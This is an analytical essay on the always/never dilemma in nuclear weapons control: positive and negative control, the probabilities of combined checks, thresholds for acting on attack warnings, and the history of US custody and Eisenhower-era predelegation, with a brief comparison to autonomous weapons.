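# The Always/Never Dilemma in Weapons Control, from Nuclear Command to Autonomous Weapons

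## The two demands: always fire on a valid order, never otherwise

A state with nuclear weapons wants them to fire whenever its leaders give a valid order, even after an attack has wrecked much of the force. It also wants them never to fire otherwise, whether through accident, mistake or unauthorized use. Most measures that help with one demand make the other harder to meet. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over the American arsenal.

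The crew of an American Minuteman missile site must act within minutes of a valid launch order and must never launch without one. To launch, the officers unlock a safe and turn two keys at the same moment in locks 12 feet apart, and a second launch centre or an airborne command post has to concur, according to AMU Edge's account from the National Museum of the Air Force. Crews have kept watch day and night since the early 1960s, and no launch order has ever come. Missile submarine crews keep the same watch under water. Time's *Living with Mega-Death* described boats on 70-day patrols, each trailing a 2,400-foot antenna that would receive a launch order and also picked up routine instructions, equipment tests and 40-word messages from the crew's families.

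Under Feaver's definition, which he and Kristin Thompson Sharp restate in their chapter of SIPRI's *Governing the Bomb* (2010), a weapon must explode as planned every time the authorised leaders direct it and stay inert every time they have not. Meeting the first demand requires forces that survive an attack, weapons that work and communications that hold. The second requires protection against accidents and against people who act without authority. Insiders in the US nuclear establishment speak of the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* combines both demands in one definition: systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorised use while precluding or delaying any other detonation.

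The always demand serves deterrence. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that an adversary who thinks a first strike could disable the American arsenal has a powerful incentive to strike early in a crisis. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) reported a later Cold War form of this worry, that the United States was a "paper tiger" because an attack on its command structure would leave it unable to retaliate. The never demand rests on the size of the harm. Feaver testified that a single detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilisation.

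The two demands are logically compatible, since together they mean that a weapon fires if, and only if, someone with authority has ordered it. But nobody in the system can observe authority directly. A crew has to infer from a message, a code and a procedure whether the order is real, possibly while an enemy is destroying the channels that carry it. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents, concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that commanders had been "asked to do the impossible". In the passage, which Milan reprints in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that political leaders wanted the commands to be able to attack at any hour of any day, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic strike, and in all that time to have no serious accident and no unauthorised use. He judged that the commands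 did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. His "impossible" is thus a claim about organisations, which he thinks have inherent limits on how safe they can be, however competent their members.

Officials hold "never" to a much stricter numerical standard than "always". Under normal conditions, the Department of Defense allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon detonates prematurely at any point in its life. For 1,000 weapons, that comes to at most about a one-in-a-million chance over all their lifetimes. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the US Office of the Historian, reports as a success a late-1950s test in which the order to attack reached 95 per cent of the bombers already in the air. A force with weapons to spare can still retaliate if one bomber in twenty misses the order, but it cannot tolerate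 a single wrongful detonation. In practice, then, "always" is a standard for the force as a whole, while "never" applies to each weapon. The one-in-a-billion limit covers only the hardware before it receives its enabling and arming signals, so it does not limit the chance that a person sends those signals wrongly.

### Positive and negative control

Specialists use the term positive control for measures that make sure the force carries out an authorised order, and negative control for those that prevent any use without authority. The physicist Zia Mian (2012), in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, adds that positive control describes how the system should behave in war, while negative control is the stronger constraint in peacetime. For negative control, Mian also specifies that a unit holding a weapon should be unable to fire it without approval, rather than just forbidden to.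 This requires a physical barrier as well as a rule, such as a lock or a missing part that someone else keeps.

US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, measures positive control. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), the command requires end-to-end tests, from sending the message to releasing the weapon, and annual reports on the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

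The terms can mislead readers of older documents. Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber command during the Cold War, used "positive control" for a procedure in which bombers took off on warning and turned back at a set point unless they received a "go" message. "Positive" referred to the need for an affirmative order. In Feaver's terms this is a negative control, because bombers that receive no message do not attack. The Department of Defense also uses "positive control" to describe a weapon in secure custody. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, notes that writers have given the pair several meanings and that neither term is intuitive.

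### From sensor to weapon

A retaliatory launch depends on six links: sensor, decision, order, authentication, crew and weapon. Each can fail silent, so that a weapon stays inert when it should fire, or fail toward firing. Whether a silent failure counts as good depends on which of the two demands one applies. If a part breaks and the weapon does not fire, engineers say it failed safe. If so many parts break that the country cannot retaliate, Feaver says the system has failed "impotent". In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, Vipin Narang (2019) uses "fail deadly" for a force whose holders can fire when they lose contact with the central command.

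Sensors give no warning when they miss an attack or are destroyed by it, and they make wrongful firing more likely when they show an attack that isn't there. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, warned Strategic Air Command of a missile attack. The false alarm was caused by a software test that simulated a launch from Cuba, together with a Soviet satellite that happened to be on the screen. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises the case from Sagan's research.

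The decision to fire belongs to a person, who may be dead, ill, out of reach or slow to decide. American law provides a line of successors, but Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, doubt that more than a handful of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war. A leader can also wrongly order a launch, by believing a false warning or by judging badly. Codes and locks further down the chain of command cannot stop such an order, because it is genuine.

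An order must then reach the forces that will carry it out. According to Mian, military planners have most feared that an enemy would cut the lines and prevent this. The opposite failure is that forces receive a signal nobody with authority sent. Three days before the Moorestown alarm, a bear climbing a fence set off a base's perimeter security. The wrong klaxon sounded at another base, and crews prepared nuclear-armed F-106A interceptors for take-off.

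Authentication is meant to catch invalid orders. American missile and submarine crews need a code from outside to launch, so they cannot act on a launch message that lacks the right one. But a conscientious crew will also reject a genuine order if the message is damaged or the codes don't match. A crew may also accept a forgery, or an order from an officer who holds the real codes but lacks the authority to use them. Even perfect authentication only establishes where a message came from, not whether the sender had good grounds for sending it.

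The crew may be dead, or may refuse to fire. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told senators that the armed forces may refuse an illegal order, as PBS reported in *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017). A refusal therefore counts as a failure of the always demand only when the order was legal. The main defences against a crew firing on its own initiative are the rule that no one works alone with a weapon and the screening of personnel. Mian reports that between 1975 and 1990 the United States disqualified 3 to 5 per cent of its nuclear personnel each year, for reasons such as drugs, serious crime or negligence. Although the screening caught these people, all of them had passed an earlier check and had been working with nuclear weapons until they were disqualified.

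The weapon is the last link in the chain. It may turn out to be a dud, or a crash or fire may set it off. The Air Force chief of staff stressed in 1958 that nobody can recall a missile after launch, unlike a bomber. By then it is too late to correct an error made at any earlier link.

In practice, the system is less orderly than this sequence. Mian writes that operators of SAGE, an American air-defence warning and control system, found that nobody could specify every contingency in advance, and they soon developed their own unwritten procedures. Feaver described a "paradox of control": the more tightly commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds that the commanders may not know about or understand. A new safeguard in one part of the system can therefore create a weakness in another.

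### Three kinds of unwanted use

People use "accidental nuclear war" loosely, and it covers events with little in common.

Accidental use, in Feaver's sense, is a launch or detonation that nobody intended. Sloppy handling and faulty design are typical causes. Unauthorised use is deliberate. Arceneaux, drawing on Feaver, describes two routes to it: people in the chain of command may subvert it for their own purposes, or a field commander may fire to prevent defeat. Feaver puts use by a third party, such as a thief, in a separate category, though the thief and the rogue officer pose much the same problem for the design of a lock. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) also separates accidental from deliberate use, with one standard for weapons in accidents and another for deliberate arming or launching.

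Authorised use on false information fits neither description. Suppose the president had received the Moorestown warning, believed it and ordered retaliation. The order would have been genuine, the codes correct and the crews obedient. A country would have started a nuclear war because of a software test, but the weapons would still have met the letter of "never" under Feaver's definition, because the authorised leaders had directed their use.

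This gap in the definition has practical consequences. Better warhead design reduces accidents, and codes and two-person rules reduce unauthorised use, but none of these prevents a mistaken order from the top. Better warning and more time to check it make such an order less likely. Feaver told the Senate that the best reforms give the president and advisers longer to deliberate without leaving the arsenal unusable in a crisis. The always demand therefore limits how much time reforms can add, which makes mistaken orders harder to guard against than faulty wiring.

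### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver and Geers describe the problem American policymakers faced as a trilemma. Besides always and never, policymakers wanted nuclear weapons to be under the highest level of civilian control, far above the level they wanted for ordinary weapons.

The "never" requirement rules out use without authority, but it doesn't guarantee civilian control, because the definition mentions only "authorized leaders", and those leaders could be generals. Arceneaux points out that military dictatorships governed Pakistan for most of its nuclear history. Under those governments, commanders faced the full always/never dilemma with no civilian authority above them to protect. Any nuclear force faces the dilemma, while the trilemma applies to states that want elected civilians to make the decision.

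For those states, the third demand is separate from the other two. Under predelegation, a president gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. A general who fires strictly within those terms violates neither "always" nor "never", yet no civilian made the decision that day. According to Feaver and Geers, predelegation keeps legal authority with the president, who can set the terms as narrowly as he or she likes, but it gives actual control to an officer. If only the president can order use, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* describes the American system, civilian control is at its maximum on paper, but meeting the "always" demand depends on whether the president or a lawful successor is alive and reachable.

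### Firing on an order and firing on a description

In every case so far, the weapon waits for an order. Someone with authority decides at a particular moment, on the facts then available, and the crew has to verify that the order came from that person. American designers apply the same principle inside the warhead. Modern safety rules require two independent switches that block the firing system. The first unlocks only on a signal of human intent. The Department of Defense states that the weapon cannot store this signal, so a person has to enter it. The second unlocks when the warhead senses that it is following its expected flight path, and the weapon often does store the pattern used to recognise that path.

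An autonomous weapon attacks targets that fit a description. A commander specifies the description in advance, such as any radar transmitting in a certain band within a certain area, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to it. The commander has still given an order, but it is an order to attack a kind of target, and the commander may not know which object the weapon will strike, or when.

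A crew can use a code to check that an order is genuine, but no code can confirm that an object matching a weapon's target description is one the commander meant. A weapon set to attack radars in a certain band could destroy a civilian radar transmitting in that band, even if the attack passed every check on authority and there was no malfunction or disobedience. The most similar kind of unwanted nuclear use is a launch on a valid order prompted by a false warning, except that here the mistake about the facts can occur after the last person has acted.

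## Why guarding against one error invites the other

A crew's check of a launch code can fail, and so can an autonomous weapon's check of a target. Suppose a check passes a genuine order with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*. The always side of the dilemma requires *a* close to one, and the never side requires *b* close to zero.

An example with *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.1 shows how the two conflict. The numbers are invented because the real American ones are secret, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

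### Combining imperfect checks

Some safeguards, such as the two-person rule, require every check to agree before an order goes through. Suppose each check passes a genuine order with probability *a* = 0.98 and a false one with probability *b* = 0.1. If *n* checks fail independently, a genuine order gets through with probability *a*ⁿ and a false one with probability *b*ⁿ. For two checks, these probabilities are 0.960 and 0.01. The second check stops nine in ten of the false orders that got past the first, but it also roughly doubles the share of genuine orders that fail, from 2 to 4 per cent.

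The same multiplication applies to any steps that must all succeed, including those nobody thinks of as safeguards. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute gives the example of a missile that works with probability 0.90 and a crew that receives and carries out a valid order with probability 0.85. Together they deliver a weapon with probability 0.765. American planners collect both figures, but Hayes found that they omit the crew's when calculating the chance that a weapon reaches its target.

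If an order can travel over *m* channels and any one of them is enough, the order fails only if every channel fails. A genuine order therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ and a false one with probability 1 − (1 − *b*)ᵐ. With three channels, these probabilities are 0.99999 and 0.271, so almost no genuine orders fail, but more than a quarter of false ones get through.

A third arrangement has three checks and acts when at least two approve the order. A genuine order passes with probability *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*), which is 0.9988, and a false one with probability 0.028. Both probabilities are better than those of a single check.

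| Rule | Genuine order passes | False order passes |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Two of two | 0.960 | 0.01 |
| Any of three | 0.99999 | 0.271 |
| Two of three | 0.9988 | 0.028 |
| Three of five | 0.9999 | 0.0086 |

A three-of-five rule also does better than a two-of-two rule on both safety and readiness, so a given gain in safety does not always require the same loss of readiness.

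### Moving along the trade-off and improving it

Engineers studied this problem in relay circuits. A relay can fail to close or to open when it should, and so can a circuit built from many relays. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* treats relays and juries as versions of one problem and works out the conditions under which the best design is a "*k* out of *n*" rule, which acts when at least *k* of the *n* parts agree.

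The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) applied the idea to organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asking how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, which is the *a*ⁿ case, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees that accept a project if at least *k* of their *n* members approve it. They found that when a committee of fixed size requires a larger consensus, it accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. A larger committee with a suitably adjusted rule can choose better projects overall, though it costs more to run.

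They also point out that a hierarchy tends to be slow because its members evaluate a project one after another. In business, delay reduces a project's value. For a crew with a few minutes to launch, a check that takes too long has the same effect as rejecting the order.

So changing *k* with *n* fixed moves a system along the trade-off, but adding checks or making each one more accurate can improve both sides. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, draw the same distinction in medicine. In their illustration, radiologists who call for follow-up at a lower suspicion of breast cancer find 95 of 100 cancers instead of 80, but they also raise false alarms for 50 of 100 healthy women instead of 20. In one experiment, a checklist and a computed probability of cancer made general radiologists more accurate. They could find 80 of 100 cancers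 instead of 67 with no more false alarms, or keep finding 67 and cut false alarms from 20 to 8.

In theory this kind of improvement has no limit. Sah (1991) describes the Moore–Shannon theorem, under which enough unreliable parts can make a system as reliable as desired. Sah considers the theorem of little practical use because complete reliability would take infinitely many parts. The example shows how quickly the number of parts needed grows. Nine checks that must all agree would let through only one false order in a billion but block about one genuine order in six. A simple majority could let through equally few false orders while blocking almost no genuine ones, but it would need 35 checks.

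Nobody has 35 independent ways to verify a launch order, and independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that one false order in a hundred passes every check, perhaps because all the checks rely on the same stolen code or faulty software. Requiring an order to pass three checks would then let through about 1.1 per cent of false orders instead of 0.1 per cent, and adding more checks could never bring the figure below 1 per cent. The always side has the same weakness. If one strike in twenty cuts every channel at once, the chance that an order gets through cannot exceed 95 per cent, however many channels there are.

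For this reason, the number of safeguards says little about safety unless one also knows what they have in common. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System*, recommends that the United States put less weight on cost-effectiveness in nuclear command and more on redundancy and on avoiding common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several parts. The last two belong together because redundancy helps little if the backup fails along with the original.

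### How much evidence is enough

None of this settles how many checks should have to agree before anyone acts. That depends on how likely a real attack was beforehand and on how bad each mistake would be. Radar and signal engineers worked out the general rule in the 1950s. In the form that Swets and colleagues credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), and in the language of attack warning, it says to act when

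P(evidence | attack) ÷ P(evidence | no attack) > [P(no attack) ÷ P(attack)] × [loss from acting wrongly ÷ loss from wrongly holding back]

The left-hand side, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence points to an attack. The right-hand side is the prior odds against an attack multiplied by the ratio of the two losses. Each loss is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one in the same situation.

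In the example, each "yes" from a check multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.98/0.1, or 9.8, and each "no" divides it by 0.9/0.02, or 45. The ratio is therefore 941 if all three checks give a yes, about 2.1 if two do, and about 0.005 if only one does. The best rule is to require three yeses if the right-hand side is above 2.1, two if it is between 0.005 and 2.1, and one if it is below 0.005. *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems* (Sah, 1990) derives a general formula that gives the same cut-offs.

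The middle range is wide enough that two people whose estimates of the right-hand side differ by a factor of 400 could both favour a two-out-of-three rule. Nuclear warning probably lies outside that range. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is one in 10,000, and that the two mistakes are equally bad. The right-hand side is then 9,999, so even three agreeing sensors would not justify acting. Four would fall just short, and five would be enough.

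A crisis changes the prior odds. If an attack has a one-in-ten chance, the right-hand side falls to 9, and a single sensor is enough. Something like this happened at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. According to Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command quoted in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. Once intelligence pointed to war, the command needed only one sensor to make such a report.

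With the invented numbers, a false warning has a 1 per cent chance of passing in calm times, when both sensors must agree, and a 19 per cent chance in a crisis, when either is enough. Under the decision rule, it is correct to relax the requirement when an attack becomes more likely, but how far depends on how much more likely it has become. If the chance of an attack had risen only from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a warning from a single sensor would still be far from enough.

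Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply the rule to attack warning and count losses in deaths. Using the record of wars between states since 1816, they estimate that NATO has about an 8.8 per cent chance of being attacked each year. They conclude that launching on warning, before the incoming missiles land, would require an unachievably low false-alarm rate if there were no limit on the size of the retaliation. But if satellites confirmed that only ten missiles were coming, each able to kill at most a million people, they think a likelihood ratio of about six could be enough.

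The warning against open-ended retaliation looks sturdier than the exception for ten missiles. The 8.8 per cent is a yearly figure and covers conventional wars. The benchmark false-alarm probability, 0.001, comes from radar target detection, where it would normally apply to a single look. At that rate, a sensor that looked once every half hour would raise 17 or 18 false alarms a year. Putting both figures on the same time scale, and counting only nuclear attacks, would greatly raise the standard of evidence required, which supports the warning and undermines the exception.

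The losses are harder still to estimate. Deaths can be counted in principle, but launching wrongly might start a war that would otherwise never have happened, and a state that fails to retaliate might lose its independence. There is no agreed way to compare these losses, though people can still argue about what would change the ratio. Davis thinks the United States could reasonably delay its response to a surprise nuclear attack for many hours. If so, a president who wrongly disbelieves a warning loses time and some weapons but keeps the ability to retaliate. Holding back then does less harm, so launching requires stronger evidence, even if the sensors are no better.

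The opposing argument, which Davis traces to Cold War advice to presidents, is that nobody could be certain the command system would still work after an attack. That uncertainty makes the potential harm from holding back look much greater. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, built a reliability model of the American warning system to compare four response policies, including waiting for impact and launching under attack. A better model of the sensors can supply the left-hand side of the rule, but it cannot settle how much harm a delay would do.

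### Small yearly risks and uneven experience

A yearly risk that looks small can become substantial over decades. If the chance of a wrongful launch is 0.001 each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. At 0.01 a year, it is almost 40 per cent. Keeping the 50-year risk below 1 per cent requires a yearly chance of no more than about one in 5,000. These figures are based on a constant yearly risk, but the real risk surely varies, since a few weeks of crisis may carry more risk than a decade of calm.

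Failures on the always side add up differently, because they can happen only when someone gives a valid order. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such an order within 50 years, and a 10 per cent chance that the system then fails to carry it out, the chance of that failure over the period is only 0.5 per cent. But an unreliable system can matter even if no order ever comes, because it weakens deterrence.

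This difference also affects what people can learn. The never side is tested every day, whenever crews handle weapons or sensors pick up something odd. According to Barrett and colleagues, American officers held between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year to evaluate possible missile attacks from 1977 to 1983, and either none or two a year at the next level. No American warning is known to have reached the third level, at which the president would decide whether to launch. People can learn a good deal about sensors and procedures from these partial failures.

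There is much less evidence about the final decision. Barrett and colleagues needed a probability that leaders would launch after a mistaken warning reached them, but their estimates mostly reflect a lack of data. For calm periods, they found one usable case, in 1995, when Russian leaders decided not to respond to a Norwegian scientific rocket that at first looked like a possible submarine-launched missile. From that case, their method gives an average estimate of one in three. For a crisis, they found no cases, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two.

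A clean record is only weak evidence that the risk of wrongful nuclear use is low. If the yearly chance were one in 1,000, the chance of getting through 80 years without any wrongful use would be 92 per cent. If it were one in 100, the chance would still be 45 per cent. The clean record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, which makes it weaker evidence than a single "yes" from one of the imperfect checks above. It would take about 3,000 clean years to rule out a yearly risk above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

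*What Are the Odds* (2018) uses Bayesian methods to estimate the chance of nuclear war from this kind of limited evidence and puts the combined risk from three pathways quite high. It also grants that assured knowledge is impossible. With so few data, such an estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls such probabilities "fuzzy" and asks how decision-makers should treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

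Real launches do not test the always side daily. The United States runs simulated Minuteman launches twice a year and grades the radio links between its airborne launch controllers and the missile sites. The Nautilus Institute reports that connectivity of 99 per cent counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. In 2019 General John Hyten, who then headed Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, and that he couldn't effectively explain why the system worked so well.

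Those are peacetime results. In a nuclear war, explosions would disturb radio signals, aircraft would move out of range, and generators would run out of fuel. Hayes cites Ashton Carter's argument from the 1980s that an estimate of wartime connectivity would rest on so many assumptions that a single probability would mean little. A more realistic test would have crews improvise when their normal procedures broke down, but Hayes objects that this would undermine the authentication and control that the system exists to enforce. Fully rehearsing the always side would therefore weaken the never side.

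### An opponent who picks the weaker side

The errors discussed so far arise by chance, but an opponent can also change *a* and *b* on purpose by blocking genuine orders or forging false ones.

If a weapon acts when *k* of *n* channels carry the order, an opponent has to fake *k* channels to forge an order and block *n* − *k* + 1 to stop a genuine one. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With three channels, letting any one suffice forces the opponent to block all three but lets a single forgery through. Requiring all three to agree does the reverse. If two of the three must agree, the opponent has to defeat two channels either way. Only a larger *n* makes both attacks harder, and then only if the opponent can't defeat several channels with a single action.

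A designer who faces only accidents can accept a weakness that rarely matters. An opponent will look for that weakness, so strengthening the side that is already stronger achieves nothing. Which side is weaker depends on how difficult each attack is and what the opponent wants. A nuclear rival planning a first strike has an obvious reason to block the order to retaliate, and little reason to forge a launch order against itself. A third party hoping to start a war between two others would prefer forgery. A defender facing a drone may gain from either blocking or deceiving it, by jamming its link or showing it a decoy.

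Coded messages ease the conflict between always and never. If the same authenticated order goes out over ten channels, an opponent has to block all ten to stop it, but a forger has to break the code whichever channel they use. As long as the code stays secret, adding channels makes a real order more likely to arrive and a forged one hardly more likely to succeed. Someone who stole the code could forge orders on any of the channels.

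An opponent has the same choice with warning systems. Standley and colleagues note that an adversary who can use cyber operations to lower the chance of detection has more to gain from attacking. An article in War on the Rocks argues that modern command systems are more vulnerable to such interference because they rely more on computers, and that launching under attack requires accurate warning data. A defender who fears being blinded may respond by treating a loss of sensor data as suspicious. According to Blair's account, NORAD would have counted an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. That rule made it harder to hide an attack by disabling a sensor, but it also meant that an ordinary breakdown, or sabotage by a third party, could have contributed to a false warning during a crisis.

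## Who may order nuclear use: custody, central control and authority given in advance

An opponent can also try to prevent retaliation by attacking the people entitled to order it. If only one person can give a valid order, killing that person or cutting their communications may disable the whole force, but each additional person with that authority could also start a war. Who holds the weapons and who may order their use therefore strongly affects the balance between always and never.

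### Civilian custody and how it ended

The United States began close to the "never" side of the dilemma. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all atomic weapons in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, and let only the president transfer them to the armed forces. The dispute over custody that followed lasted about 21 years, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

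Officers argued that they couldn't be ready to use bombs that another agency held. In a 1948 memorandum, the military added that when two authorities control one function, someone may fail to act out of confusion. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were complicated and needed constant inspection by people skilled enough to improve them. President Truman sided with the civilians in July 1948, a month after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began. He had just sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

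The armed forces soon did most of the custody work anyway. At one storage site, about 500 military personnel guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons alongside 11 commission employees. But the forces still needed a transfer from the commission before they could use a bomb. This was a physical barrier as well as a legal one, because the nuclear material for early bombs came in a separate capsule. From 1950 Truman let the forces keep bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the commission kept the capsules in the United States, ready to fly out if the president approved. This arrangement served the "never" goal by making unauthorized use harder, but it weakened the "always" goal because the bombs could not be used until the capsules had been flown to them at the start of a war.

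Truman sent a few capsules to Guam in 1951, and in 1953 Eisenhower allowed more at bases where the United States alone could decide on deployment. In 1955 he made an exception for weapons above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. These could go to military bases, but the commission's custodians went with them, and a custodian had to be present when anyone inserted a capsule. A practice alert that June had exposed serious delays in authorising transfers. In 1956 Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons whenever a senior commander declared a defence emergency. The commission also began appointing the commanders of ships and bomber bases as its custodians, so the same officers guarded the weapons for the civilian commission and stood ready to use them.

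Eisenhower gave the military custody of all dispersed weapons in 1959, by which time the stockpile had grown from about 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305. A revised agreement in 1960 slightly tightened control of the weapons the commission still held, which it would now release only on an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or higher authority. President Johnson transferred the last of these to the military in 1967. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) gives speed as a main reason for military custody. Missiles in silos and submarines already had their warheads fitted, and the time for decisions had shrunk from hours to minutes, which left no useful role for civilian custodians.

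### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

Once the military held the weapons, civilian control rested on the rule that only the president could order their use. Eisenhower had already made an exception in 1956, when he authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. In May 1957 *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 1957), written by two State Department officials, advised the secretary of state to accept a broader plan that would let the head of Strategic Air Command use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack had cut off communication with the president.

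Eisenhower signed a general authorisation on 22 May 1957, and his officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions for individual commanders. The version for the bomber force appears, with long deletions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. It applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. It allowed nuclear use to defend American territory and nearby waters, to defend American forces abroad, and to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the United States. Commanders could retaliate without the president's order only if communications had failed and officers had confirmed the attack through procedures he had approved. The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor. Commanders also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority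 "through accident or misinformation".

The instructions covered a major assault on large American forces abroad, even if the attack was not nuclear. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) concludes that the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany using conventional weapons.

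Eisenhower tried to limit how many commanders held advance authority. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Each would certify that nobody else had seen them. Feaver and Geers also say that up to seven commanders, all three- or four-star officers, had authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The original authorisation, as quoted in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, allowed authority to extend further, to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtained many of these documents, Eisenhower insisted in December 1958 that a commander at that level, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, should receive authority only with specific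 presidential approval.

Allies were a harder problem, because many of the weapons would have been fired from their territory or exploded over it. At the June 1958 meeting, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles predicted that the instructions would leak and that allied governments would then try to restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces. Historians disagree about Eisenhower's reaction. Feaver and Geers emphasise his remarks on the weakness of coalitions and his reminder, taken from Clausewitz, that war is a political act and civil authorities will seek to control it. Burr thinks Eisenhower was not very worried about a leak because he trusted in tight secrecy. The final instructions made nuclear use from allied soil subject to agreements with the host government, "if any", so the clause did not protect an ally that had no such agreement.

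In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* (September 1964), McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, summarized four emergencies in which commanders could order nuclear use.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or from space | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
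| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, in retaliation | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

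The second case required the most judgement from a commander, who had to predict that a submarine was about to fire and could then destroy it with a nuclear weapon. In the other cases, an attack had already begun.

Bundy was writing during an election campaign. The Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, had spoken publicly about predelegation, and Johnson had answered in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told Johnson that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". He suggested admitting that instructions existed for very specialised contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the record.

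### "Furtherance" and what remains secret

By March 1964 the instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". When the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on them that month, a military aide noted that if commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would decide, or Defense Secretary Robert McNamara if there was no vice president. The country had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House, not McNamara, was next in line, as Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*.

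On 14 October 1968 McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, recommended three changes to the orders. According to the minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Clifford said the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. Under the new orders, commanders could respond against one country and on a limited scale, which would matter if the attack was small or accidental. Commanders would also answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The third change split the instructions into two documents, with a separate summary of agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the revision essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the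 next day.

The old orders served the "always" side of the dilemma by leaving a surviving commander little to decide, but they also meant that an accident by one country could have led to nuclear attacks on both the Soviet Union and China. It is unclear how this fits with Bundy's summary four years earlier, which named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation. Burr suggests that the 1964 instructions lacked a provision for sparing China, although by then the main war plan let a president do so. If that is right, attacking both countries, the most destructive feature of the orders, may have been an oversight.

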